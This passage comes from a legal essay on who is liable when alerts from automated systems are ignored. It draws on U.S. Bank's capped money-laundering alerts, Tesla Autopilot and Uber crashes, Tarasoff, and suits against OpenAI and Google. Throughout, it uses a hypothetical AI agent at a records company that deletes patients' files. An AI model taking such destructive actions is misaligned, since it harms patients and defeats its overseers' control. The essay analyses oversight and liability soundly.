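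The bank usually justified the cuts by saying that queries were better at finding suspicious activity, so investigators should spend their time on those. That would have been reasonable if the bank had not also capped the busiest queries. In internal documents from as early as 2005, the bank acknowledged that staffing increasingly determined the limits. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and it had 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In 2010, employees proposed a system to flag customers whose records the authorities had demanded. The officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work replied that 340 new alerts a month were not practical until the bank had staff to handle them.

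The bank also did not review many of the alerts it did generate. In June 2013, its monitoring of wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, but investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

An anti-money-laundering officer who joined in 2012 ordered the bank to stop limiting the number of alerts from the scoring tool. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with a fixed cutoff score, but chose one that would produce roughly the same 500 alerts a month. The caps on queries lasted until 2014.

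### What the bank's own tests showed

From at least 2007, the bank checked what it was missing by investigating a sample of alerts just below the cut-off, which it would normally have ignored. If hardly any had led to a report, the bank would have had good evidence that its limits were safe.

But many of these alerts did lead to reports. By October 2009 staff had tested 47 of them and filed reports on 17, or 36 per cent (the officer's memo mistakenly gave 26). In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests said that filing rates for the four queries tested had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent over the past year. In the 2009 memo, the officer had described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and warned that a regulator could argue that the bank should investigate more alerts.

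According to the agreed facts, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it did not have the resources to deal with. The minutes recorded a pretext, that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample the bank analysed.

After regulators intervened, the bank re-examined six-month periods of past transactions. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributes 1,528 of the late reports to the caps, and the rest to the bank's poor checks on high-risk customers and its failure to monitor money transfers by people without accounts.

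### The penalties

U.S. Bancorp settled with the authorities on 15 February 2018. Prosecutors filed two felony charges but agreed to defer them for two years, and the company agreed to pay $528 million. This consisted of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but accepted $70 million on top of the payments under the agreement with prosecutors. The total, including the Federal Reserve's action, was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

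The first charge concerned the bank's inadequate monitoring programme, including the caps. The second, for failing to file a suspicious activity report, seems to concern Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business. In April 2011 the monitoring system flagged an account linked to Tucker's brother, and an analyst sent the branch a list of questions. A branch employee was reluctant to ask such a valuable customer those questions. As a 30-day deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert without getting answers or filing a report. The bank did not report Tucker until November 2013, after prosecutors had served a subpoena. More investigators might have given the analyst more time but would not have made the branch more willing to question a profitable client.

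FinCEN called U.S. Bank's violations wilful, which in its civil cases means reckless disregard or wilful blindness. It had already told the industry that it regarded caps on alerts based on staff numbers as reckless. U.S. Bank fits the ordinary idea of wilful blindness better than OpenAI does in the suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, because the bank stopped looking as a result of what it kept finding.

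FinCEN also found that the bank had not met its duty to put someone in charge of compliance, although it had appointed an officer. In FinCEN's view, an appointment is not enough if the person lacks "sufficient authority, resources, or time." A deployer that names an engineer to receive alerts could fail the same test if the engineer cannot pause the agent or has no time to read the alerts. The Bank Secrecy Act does not apply to the records company, but a court could adopt FinCEN's reasoning when deciding what reasonable care requires.

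### Unread reports at Canaccord

Regulators brought a similar case in March 2026 against Canaccord Genuity, a New York stockbroker that traded heavily in very cheap shares, which are easy to manipulate. Its software produced reports of potentially suspicious trades, but staff often left them unreviewed for months or years, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). Four employees, all with other duties, were responsible for more than 100 reports, many of them daily, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA Assess an $80 Million Penalty*. Staff set some filters to reduce the volume rather than to find the riskiest trades. When FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, asked for proof of the reviews, two compliance employees falsified records. Canaccord admitted FinCEN's findings, including its failure to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports,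 and accepted an $80 million penalty, of which $40 million covered separate settlements with the SEC and FINRA. UBS agreed to a larger penalty of $125 million in August 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *UBS hit with $125 million in AML penalties* (2026). But a central failing in that case was that UBS had left more than 50,000 wire transfers unmonitored, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

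### Personal liability

In March 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former Chief Operational Risk Officer. The penalty was FinCEN's first against a bank compliance officer for failing to prevent this kind of violation, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*.

FinCEN penalized LaFontaine for failing to take sufficient action on problems he knew about. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and he had received memos about the shortage of staff. The OCC had warned the bank several times that it could face enforcement action over the caps. FinCEN also found that the bank had too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts.

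LaFontaine was a senior manager, not an investigator who had missed an alert. Canaccord's anti-money-laundering compliance officer settled with FINRA in June 2025, and FinCEN notes that this officer knew of FINRA's earlier warnings about the firm's monitoring. These cases suggest that people are most exposed when they learn that an alerting system is not working and do nothing about it. But both cases depended on financial regulators' powers over individuals, and many deployers have no such regulator. A manager at the records company would more likely be questioned as a witness in the patient's case against the company than pay a penalty.

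### Staffing in a negligence claim

Suppose the records company's engineer receives fifty alerts an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the company needs nine engineers. If a lone engineer missed the message about the deletions, the patient could argue that the company was negligent in assigning only one person to the job.

This claim needs different evidence from a claim about an ignored alert. In a case like Target's, the important facts are who received the message, what it contained, and how long they had to respond. In a case like U.S. Bank's, a claimant would look for alert volumes, staffing budgets, refused requests for more people, and tests of what the company was missing. A log that marks every alert as reviewed would not help the company much if its staff could not have done that many reviews. Canaccord's falsified records are a reason to check whether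 the logged reviews were possible.

The company could fairly reply that nobody can investigate every alert. Fewer than one in ten of the extra alerts in U.S. Bank's re-examination led to a report, so a bank that investigated them all would spend most of its effort on harmless transactions. A jury applying a reasonable-care standard would weigh that burden. It might well accept a limit on alerts if the company had set it according to risk and tested it, but U.S. Bank's limits failed the bank's own tests for years.

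Generating fewer alerts does not necessarily reduce the knowledge that the law imputes to a company. U.S. Bank's managers knew that the caps on alerts were hiding suspicious activity, and the authorities relied on that knowledge. A deployer whose managers know that its monitor suppresses genuine warnings would be in a similar position, even though its engineers cannot know the contents of alerts that the software never generated.

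A company can also match alerts to staff without hiring. Since 2015 U.S. Bank has spent more than $200 million on its monitoring, and by 2018 it had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts. But in July 2014 it had dealt with one of its riskiest unmonitored activities more cheaply, when it stopped letting people without accounts send money through its branches. The records company could likewise run fewer agents, take away their power to delete files, or let software pause any deletion that its engineers have no time to check.

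## Tesla Autopilot and the Uber test car: when the driver is expected to respond

Staff at Target and U.S. Bank had days or months to deal with an alert, but a driver supervising an automated car has seconds. The company behind the system usually relies on the driver to respond. Two fatal crashes led to very different results for the companies involved. After a 2019 crash in Florida, a civil jury divided the fault between Tesla and the driver. After a 2018 crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the driver supervising Uber's test car, but not Uber.

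### The Key Largo crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the agreed and disputed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62, with the automatic steering still on. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alert for any of them and did not brake. It ran through the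 junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

McGee had received many other alerts. In three months of owning the car, he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off after repeated signs of inattention. He often bypassed them by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout.

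About 66 seconds before the crash, McGee received a dashboard message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The order is inconsistent about what came next. According to one footnote, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, but according to another, McGee received no alert after the dashboard message. Whether there was a second alert probably made little difference, since McGee was looking for his phone on the floor and would have missed a silent message.

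McGee admitted nearly everything Tesla needed him to. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he knew it was his job to stop at signs. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

### What the claimants said Tesla should have done

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo settled with McGee separately, as Fortune (2025) reported, and sued Tesla under product liability law. They argued that the design was defective for three reasons: Tesla could have made Autopilot refuse to work on roads like this one, monitored drivers with a camera instead of checking for hands on the wheel, or made the emergency brakes respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

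The first theory resembles the Texas tyre claim. Tesla's manual warned that the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The claimants wanted software to enforce that limit.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial and dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The warning claim survived partly because a driver might find it hard to learn Autopilot's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen, according to Stempel (2025).

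In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) made a serious argument that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided this crash. Of more than 70 models with similar systems, only one, a Cadillac, used maps to restrict where the system worked, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. Tesla also argued that cars that braked for objects outside their lane would brake for phantom threats too, which could cause other crashes and teach drivers to ignore warnings.

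Causation was harder for the claimants to prove than any of this. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot, and that disabling it on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. The claimants answered that Autopilot had made him complacent. The strikeouts supported this argument, because Tesla had recorded his inattention 23 times without significantly restricting his use of the system. If Tesla had locked him out for a month after the tenth strikeout, he would at least have known that only his own driving would keep the car on the road.

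### The verdict and the appeal

The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). It found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette Law School, 2025). Compensatory damages came to about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

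Carelessness is not enough to justify punitive damages. By Tesla's account, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla also relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeal court ruled out punitive damages earlier in 2025. Its objection to the punitive award therefore looks stronger than its objection to paying any damages.

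In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Insurance Journal (2026) expected Tesla to appeal, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking that court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla claims a pre-trial agreement sets the same limit. If the court capped the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, Tesla would owe about $170 million in all. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

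Tesla has since settled other cases before trial. In one, a Model S with Autopilot on drove into a fire engine on a California motorway in February 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had allowed a fraud claim based partly on the name "Autopilot", which he considered misleading. Tesla settled that case in September 2026 on confidential terms. Another settlement, in June, concerned the death of a pedestrian.

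### Comparative fault

The jury set its percentages under comparative fault, the rule that lets a jury divide responsibility among everyone whose wrongdoing contributed to an injury. A claimant who was also careless recovers less. In Florida, a jury can assign a share to someone who is not a defendant, as this one did with McGee, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. Some other states let a claimant recover certain losses in full from any one defendant, who must then pursue the others for their shares.

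How much this rule helps a deployer depends on whom it alerted. McGee was Tesla's customer, so his 67 per cent share of the fault reduced the damages Tesla owed, just as a clinic's share would reduce what the records company owed. But the records company would have to pay any share the jury assigned to its own engineer.

### Superseding cause

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole legal cause of the crash, which would have eliminated its liability rather than just reducing it. This is a superseding cause argument, and it usually fails when the later act is what the defendant should have guarded against.

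Under section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant is liable for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful, even if another person's act also contributed. If a driver-assistance system is defective because it lets drivers stop paying attention, a crash in which the driver had stopped paying attention is the harm to expect. Bloom took a similar approach before the trial. As Stempel reports, she held that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

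Under section 452 of the older Restatement (Second), a person's failure to prevent a harm threatened by someone else's negligence is ordinarily not a superseding cause. It can become one if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted entirely to that person, through lapse of time or for some other reason. Some legislatures have passed statutes, discussed in the next section, that determine when responsibility passes between an automated car and its driver.

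Deliberate misuse can also free a defendant from liability. One of the Florida cases that Tesla cited, *Grieco v. Daiho Sangyo* (2022), concerned a driver who had inhaled computer duster. Tesla's case differs because its design depended on McGee watching the road, while the duster's maker did not depend on the driver to keep anyone safe. *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft* (1980) is a better precedent for Tesla. In that case, a pilot crashed after carelessly carrying out the pre-flight check and misusing the instruments, and a federal appeals court applying Florida law held that the aeroplane's design had not caused the crash. A careless pilot is about as foreseeable as a careless driver, so the court reviewing Tesla's case on appeal may take this argument more seriously than the jury did.

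The records company would probably fail to show that its engineer's mistake was a superseding cause, because the main criticism of relying on one engineer is that they may misread an alert. The company would have a better chance if it had told a clinic exactly what the agent was deleting and provided a working pause button, and the clinic had knowingly left the agent running for another week. A court might then find that responsibility had shifted to the clinic.

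### When the driver's conduct ended the case

Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in California in October 2023. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking, and that the Florida case was the first in which the victim was a third party. The California jury found no manufacturing defect, so it did not have to divide the fault. The verdict does not establish that a driver's carelessness frees the carmaker from liability, but a jury may well be less willing to blame a product when the claim concerns a driver who had been drinking than a roadside bystander.

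A company can also avoid liability because its system did not contribute to the harm. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (July 2026) reported on a Tesla that had killed a grandmother in her home. Federal investigators said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. If the software played no part, a court would have no reason to ask whether the driver's act was a superseding cause. Deployers should keep logs detailed enough to prove that their system did not contribute to an accident.

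### A recall that mostly added alerts

While the Florida case was pending, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined whether Autopilot's alerts kept drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path.

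In 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. Drivers braked less than a second before the crash, or not at all, in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where investigators examined their response.

These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, but NHTSA concluded that the warnings "did not adequately ensure" that drivers kept their attention on the road. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use almost anywhere. NHTSA was not dividing blame, so it could criticise the design without deciding how careless each driver had been.

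Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, most of which made existing checks stricter or easier to notice. Tesla enlarged the attention message and moved it higher on the screen in two models. It also made the checks stricter just after drivers switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls away from highways.

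Tesla added one real restriction, a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. A driver with McGee's record would have lost Autopilot several times. But Tesla did not block Autopilot on the roads where its manual advised against using it.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software, and its test centre found no difference in when the warnings began if something covered the cabin camera. These findings do not prove that the recall failed, because the crash count does not account for how far the updated cars had travelled and the test covered only one condition. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have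 published the inquiry's result.

NHTSA has since raised similar concerns about Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that a driver must also supervise. According to NHTSA (2026), in some crashes the system either did not detect that its view of the road was degraded or did not alert the driver in time to react.

Like Tesla in the recall, other deployers may first respond to an ignored alert by making alerts larger or more frequent. Later experiments on alert fatigue help explain why this can work less well than expected. If similar incidents continued after the change, a deployer facing a negligence claim would find it hard to argue that another ignored alert was unforeseeable.

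### How Uber's test car saw the pedestrian

Uber had fitted the Volvo it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, with its own experimental driving system. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign liability, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

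| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system first detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the steering wheel |

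The system discarded its record of Herzberg's movements whenever it reclassified her, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second pause because it was worried about false alarms that would make the car brake violently. The system used that second to check the hazard while the driver had a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if doing so within Uber's limits could still avoid a collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

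The driver got an alert only after the system had calculated that it could not prevent the crash, and 0.2 seconds is far too short for anyone to react. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. It relied mainly on the driver to watch the road throughout and notice an emergency without an alert.

### Relying on one driver

Rafaela Vasquez, the driver, was looking down towards a phone for much of the approach and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It identified Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

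The investigators also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the drivers in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have noticed that Vasquez was looking at a phone.

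Uber's later changes were mostly technical and apparently feasible. It began leaving the Volvo's safety systems on, kept an object's tracking history when the software reclassified it, and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe when it could not avoid one. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. As in the tyre case, a claimant might be able to use such changes to prove that a safer design was possible.

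No jury decided that question, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Blaming Vasquez would probably not have helped Uber in a civil case, because she was working for Uber at the time. Federal law would have kept the NTSB's report out of a damages case, so the family would have had to prove the same facts with other evidence.

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

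### Does the nearest human take the blame?

Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator nearest to it often absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it from criticism.

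The Arizona prosecutions fit Elish's argument well. Uber had chosen to suppress the braking, switch off Volvo's safeguards and remove the second driver, yet only Vasquez got a criminal record. But Vasquez had more control than the people Elish is most concerned about. She could have watched the road and braked, and her duty to do so did not depend on an alert.

The Florida verdict fits less well, because the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million even though it gave McGee two-thirds of the blame. Citigroup also had to pay large fines after its trader's mistake.

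Elish's argument therefore seems better at predicting criminal charges and public criticism than civil liability. A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is usually easier with one distracted driver than with a series of corporate decisions. Civil claimants need a defendant who can pay, and comparative fault lets a jury assign fault to both the driver and the company.

The engineer at the records company might lose their job, while the patient would sue the company. Elish's criticism would apply more strongly to an overloaded engineer with no power to pause the agent than to McGee or Vasquez, who only had to look up.

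## Cases in which the law accepts a warning as enough

Tesla and Uber both relied on a driver to prevent a crash, and a jury still held Tesla partly responsible. But a deployer can point to other areas of law where someone who knows of a danger can meet their duty by warning the right person. California has such a rule for therapists, and most American states have one for makers of prescription drugs. Britain's new law on automated cars is the most precise, because it fixes when responsibility passes to the person who receives an alert.

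### Therapists who told the police

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) recounts what her parents alleged happened next. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation. Moore told two campus police officers, then wrote to their chief asking for help.

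Officers detained Poddar but thought he was rational, and they released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and ordered staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. The therapists had reported the danger to the authority best placed to detain Poddar, but the court let the claim against them proceed. It held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, notifying the police, or "whatever other steps are reasonably necessary".

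Telling the police was therefore one way to meet the duty, but it might not be enough. The police had let Poddar go, so the therapists knew he was free and still dangerous, and they could still have warned Tarasoff.

The trial judge had dismissed the case before any evidence was heard. The court's ruling only allowed the parents to amend their complaint, and did not find that the therapists had been careless. Justice Mosk, who agreed with that result, doubted that the law should require more than the call to the police, but considered this a question of fact. Much like the label in the Texas tyre case, the notice to the police was thus evidence of care but did not automatically defeat the claim.

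A California statute protected the therapists, as public employees, from liability for failing to confine Poddar, so the court never decided whether reasonable care required a second attempt. It also left open whether Moore should have fought his superior's decision, though it thought doing so would be "a rather onerous duty". The Illinois court in the Darling case had imposed a similar duty on nurses.

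The records company in the clinic example would face the same difficulty as the therapists if its monitor showed the deletions continuing ten minutes after the alert. By then the company would know that the alert had not stopped them, and it would still have other ways to protect the patient.

### How California defined a sufficient notice

In 1985 California's legislature gave therapists a more predictable rule, section 43.92 of the Civil Code. Under the current wording, in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), a therapist can be liable for failing to protect someone from a patient only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to communicate the threat to both the victim and a law enforcement agency is immune from that liability.

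Moore would not have qualified for this immunity, because he told only the police. But a therapist who notifies both the police and the victim is protected even if the police do nothing and the victim ignores the message. This is probably the closest American law comes to a rule that an alert discharges a duty.

The legislature had to revise the section to make clear that it protected therapists and did not require them to act in a particular way. The original version said that the two notices "shall" discharge the duty, according to the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012). In *Ewing v Northridge* (2004), reproduced by Horty Springer, a California appeal court then said that a therapist "must" take reasonable steps to warn the victim and the police. Two years later, the California Legislature's *AB 733* (2006) recast the provision as an immunity. An amendment that took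 effect in 2013 renamed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect" without changing its substance.

A therapist who fears that a warning would provoke the patient can therefore do something else, such as arranging a hospital admission, but gives up the statutory immunity by doing so. A jury may then decide whether the alternative was reasonable. *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat*, a California standard jury instruction published by Justia, treats the two notices as a defence for the therapist to raise.

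*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states where therapists have a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 that permit them to disclose a threat. Deployers can argue by analogy to these rules, but the rules give them no immunity. The immunity in Section 43.92 covers only psychotherapists, and a court could hardly extend it to a software company when the legislature limited it so carefully. A deployer that wanted the same certainty would need a separate statute.

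### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Families in British Columbia are asking an American court to rule that an AI company has a duty like the one in Tarasoff. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police. According to Lior, OpenAI decided against it because the conversations did not meet its threshold, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The user opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

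By September, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Altman had earlier written to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

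OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits. It argued in September that courts in British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also denies that it has the special duty a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). In a filing that became public in early December, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI makes a similar argument about duty in a suit over a 2025 shooting in Florida (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

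No court appears to have ruled on the requests to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs.

These suits reverse the usual question about alerts in one respect, because OpenAI intervened by banning the account and the families complain that it warned nobody outside the company. If the court found a duty, it might well accept a prompt report to the police as enough. Such a ruling would help deployers.

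But the failure to report concerns a dangerous user, not a misbehaving system. As in the Target case, a duty to protect people from someone else's crime usually depends on a special relationship, such as the one between the therapists in Tarasoff and their patient. A deployer can owe a duty for how its own AI agent behaves without such a relationship. The families' complaints about what ChatGPT wrote to the attacker are closer to a claim about a misbehaving system, and calling the police would not necessarily be a defense to that claim.

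Lior favours a narrow duty for AI companies but sees several problems with it. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, there may be no identifiable victim to warn, and a broad duty could lead companies to surveil millions of users or to stop monitoring so that they never learn of a threat. Most of these problems are smaller when the danger comes from the deployer's own agent. If the agent is already deleting records, the deployer doesn't have to predict the harm, and pausing the agent doesn't restrict anyone's liberty.

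Lior also describes *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit in which internal alerts play a larger part. A father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son, Jonathan Gavalas, to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted or suspended it. If that is true, the flags help the father show what Google knew and would do little for Google's defence.

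### Prescription drugs and industrial buyers

The rule for suppliers of dangerous products is a better precedent for deployers than the rule for therapists, because courts developed it for businesses and it does not require the supplier to contact the person at risk. A maker of prescription drugs normally meets its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the prescribing doctor, whom courts call a "learned intermediary". The doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, and decides whether the patient gets it. If the doctor reads the warning and still prescribes carelessly, the patient can sue the doctor.

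Under section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, this rule applies only if the doctor is able to act. The maker must warn health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If it knows or has reason to know that no provider will be in that position, it must warn the patient directly.

*Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) shows why the condition matters. A nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. The maker had described this risk in a leaflet packed with the vaccine, but nobody told the baby's mother. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the maker. The clinic gave the vaccine to everyone who came, and no doctor considered whether it suited each child, so the maker could not rely on a doctor's judgement.

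New Jersey's highest court made another exception in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), which concerned a contraceptive implant that the maker had advertised directly to women. The court reasoned that a company that markets a drug directly to patients cannot rely on warning only their doctors. Few other states have followed. Patients could still make a similar argument against a records company that told them its AI agent would keep their files safe and then warned only the clinics when it did not.

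Industrial suppliers rely on section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which requires a supplier to take reasonable care to tell users about a hidden danger. Under comment n, a supplier can sometimes meet this duty by warning the buyer and leaving the buyer to warn the users. Courts consider how dangerous the product is, how reliable the buyer is, and how hard it would be for the supplier to reach the users directly.

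In *Goodbar v. Whitehead Brothers* (1984), Virginia foundry workers who had developed silicosis, a lung disease, from breathing industrial sand dust sued the companies that sold the sand to their employer. The federal trial court ruled for the suppliers because the foundry had known about silicosis for decades, the sand arrived in bulk with nowhere useful to put a label, and only the foundry could ventilate the building or make workers wear masks.

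Selling to a knowledgeable buyer does not always satisfy a supplier's duty to warn. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a broker had sold asbestos to Johns-Manville, a manufacturer that knew a great deal about the dangers. The California Supreme Court refused to rule for the broker as a matter of law, holding that the broker also had to show that it actually and reasonably relied on Johns-Manville to warn people further down the supply chain. A deployer should therefore be able to show that it agreed in advance who would respond to an alert. Arguing after an accident that the customer was sophisticated and should have coped would be less convincing.

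These rules suit a deployer that alerts either a customer with its own technical staff or a doctor whose patients' files are missing. If the records company had told the treating doctor at 2.05 that the allergy notes were unreliable, it would have a credible argument that it had done enough for that patient.

Even then, the argument is limited because both rules concern only the duty to warn. A claimant can still argue that the product should have been safer, as the tyre mechanic did. The rules also developed mainly for dangers that a supplier cannot remove without withdrawing the product. Sand suppliers could not make silica harmless to breathe or control the sand once the foundry was using it, whereas the records company can pause its agent at any time.

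### The transition demand in automated cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with a supplier that keeps control. It applies to cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves, unlike the Tesla in the Florida case. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is in a position to take control but is not controlling it.

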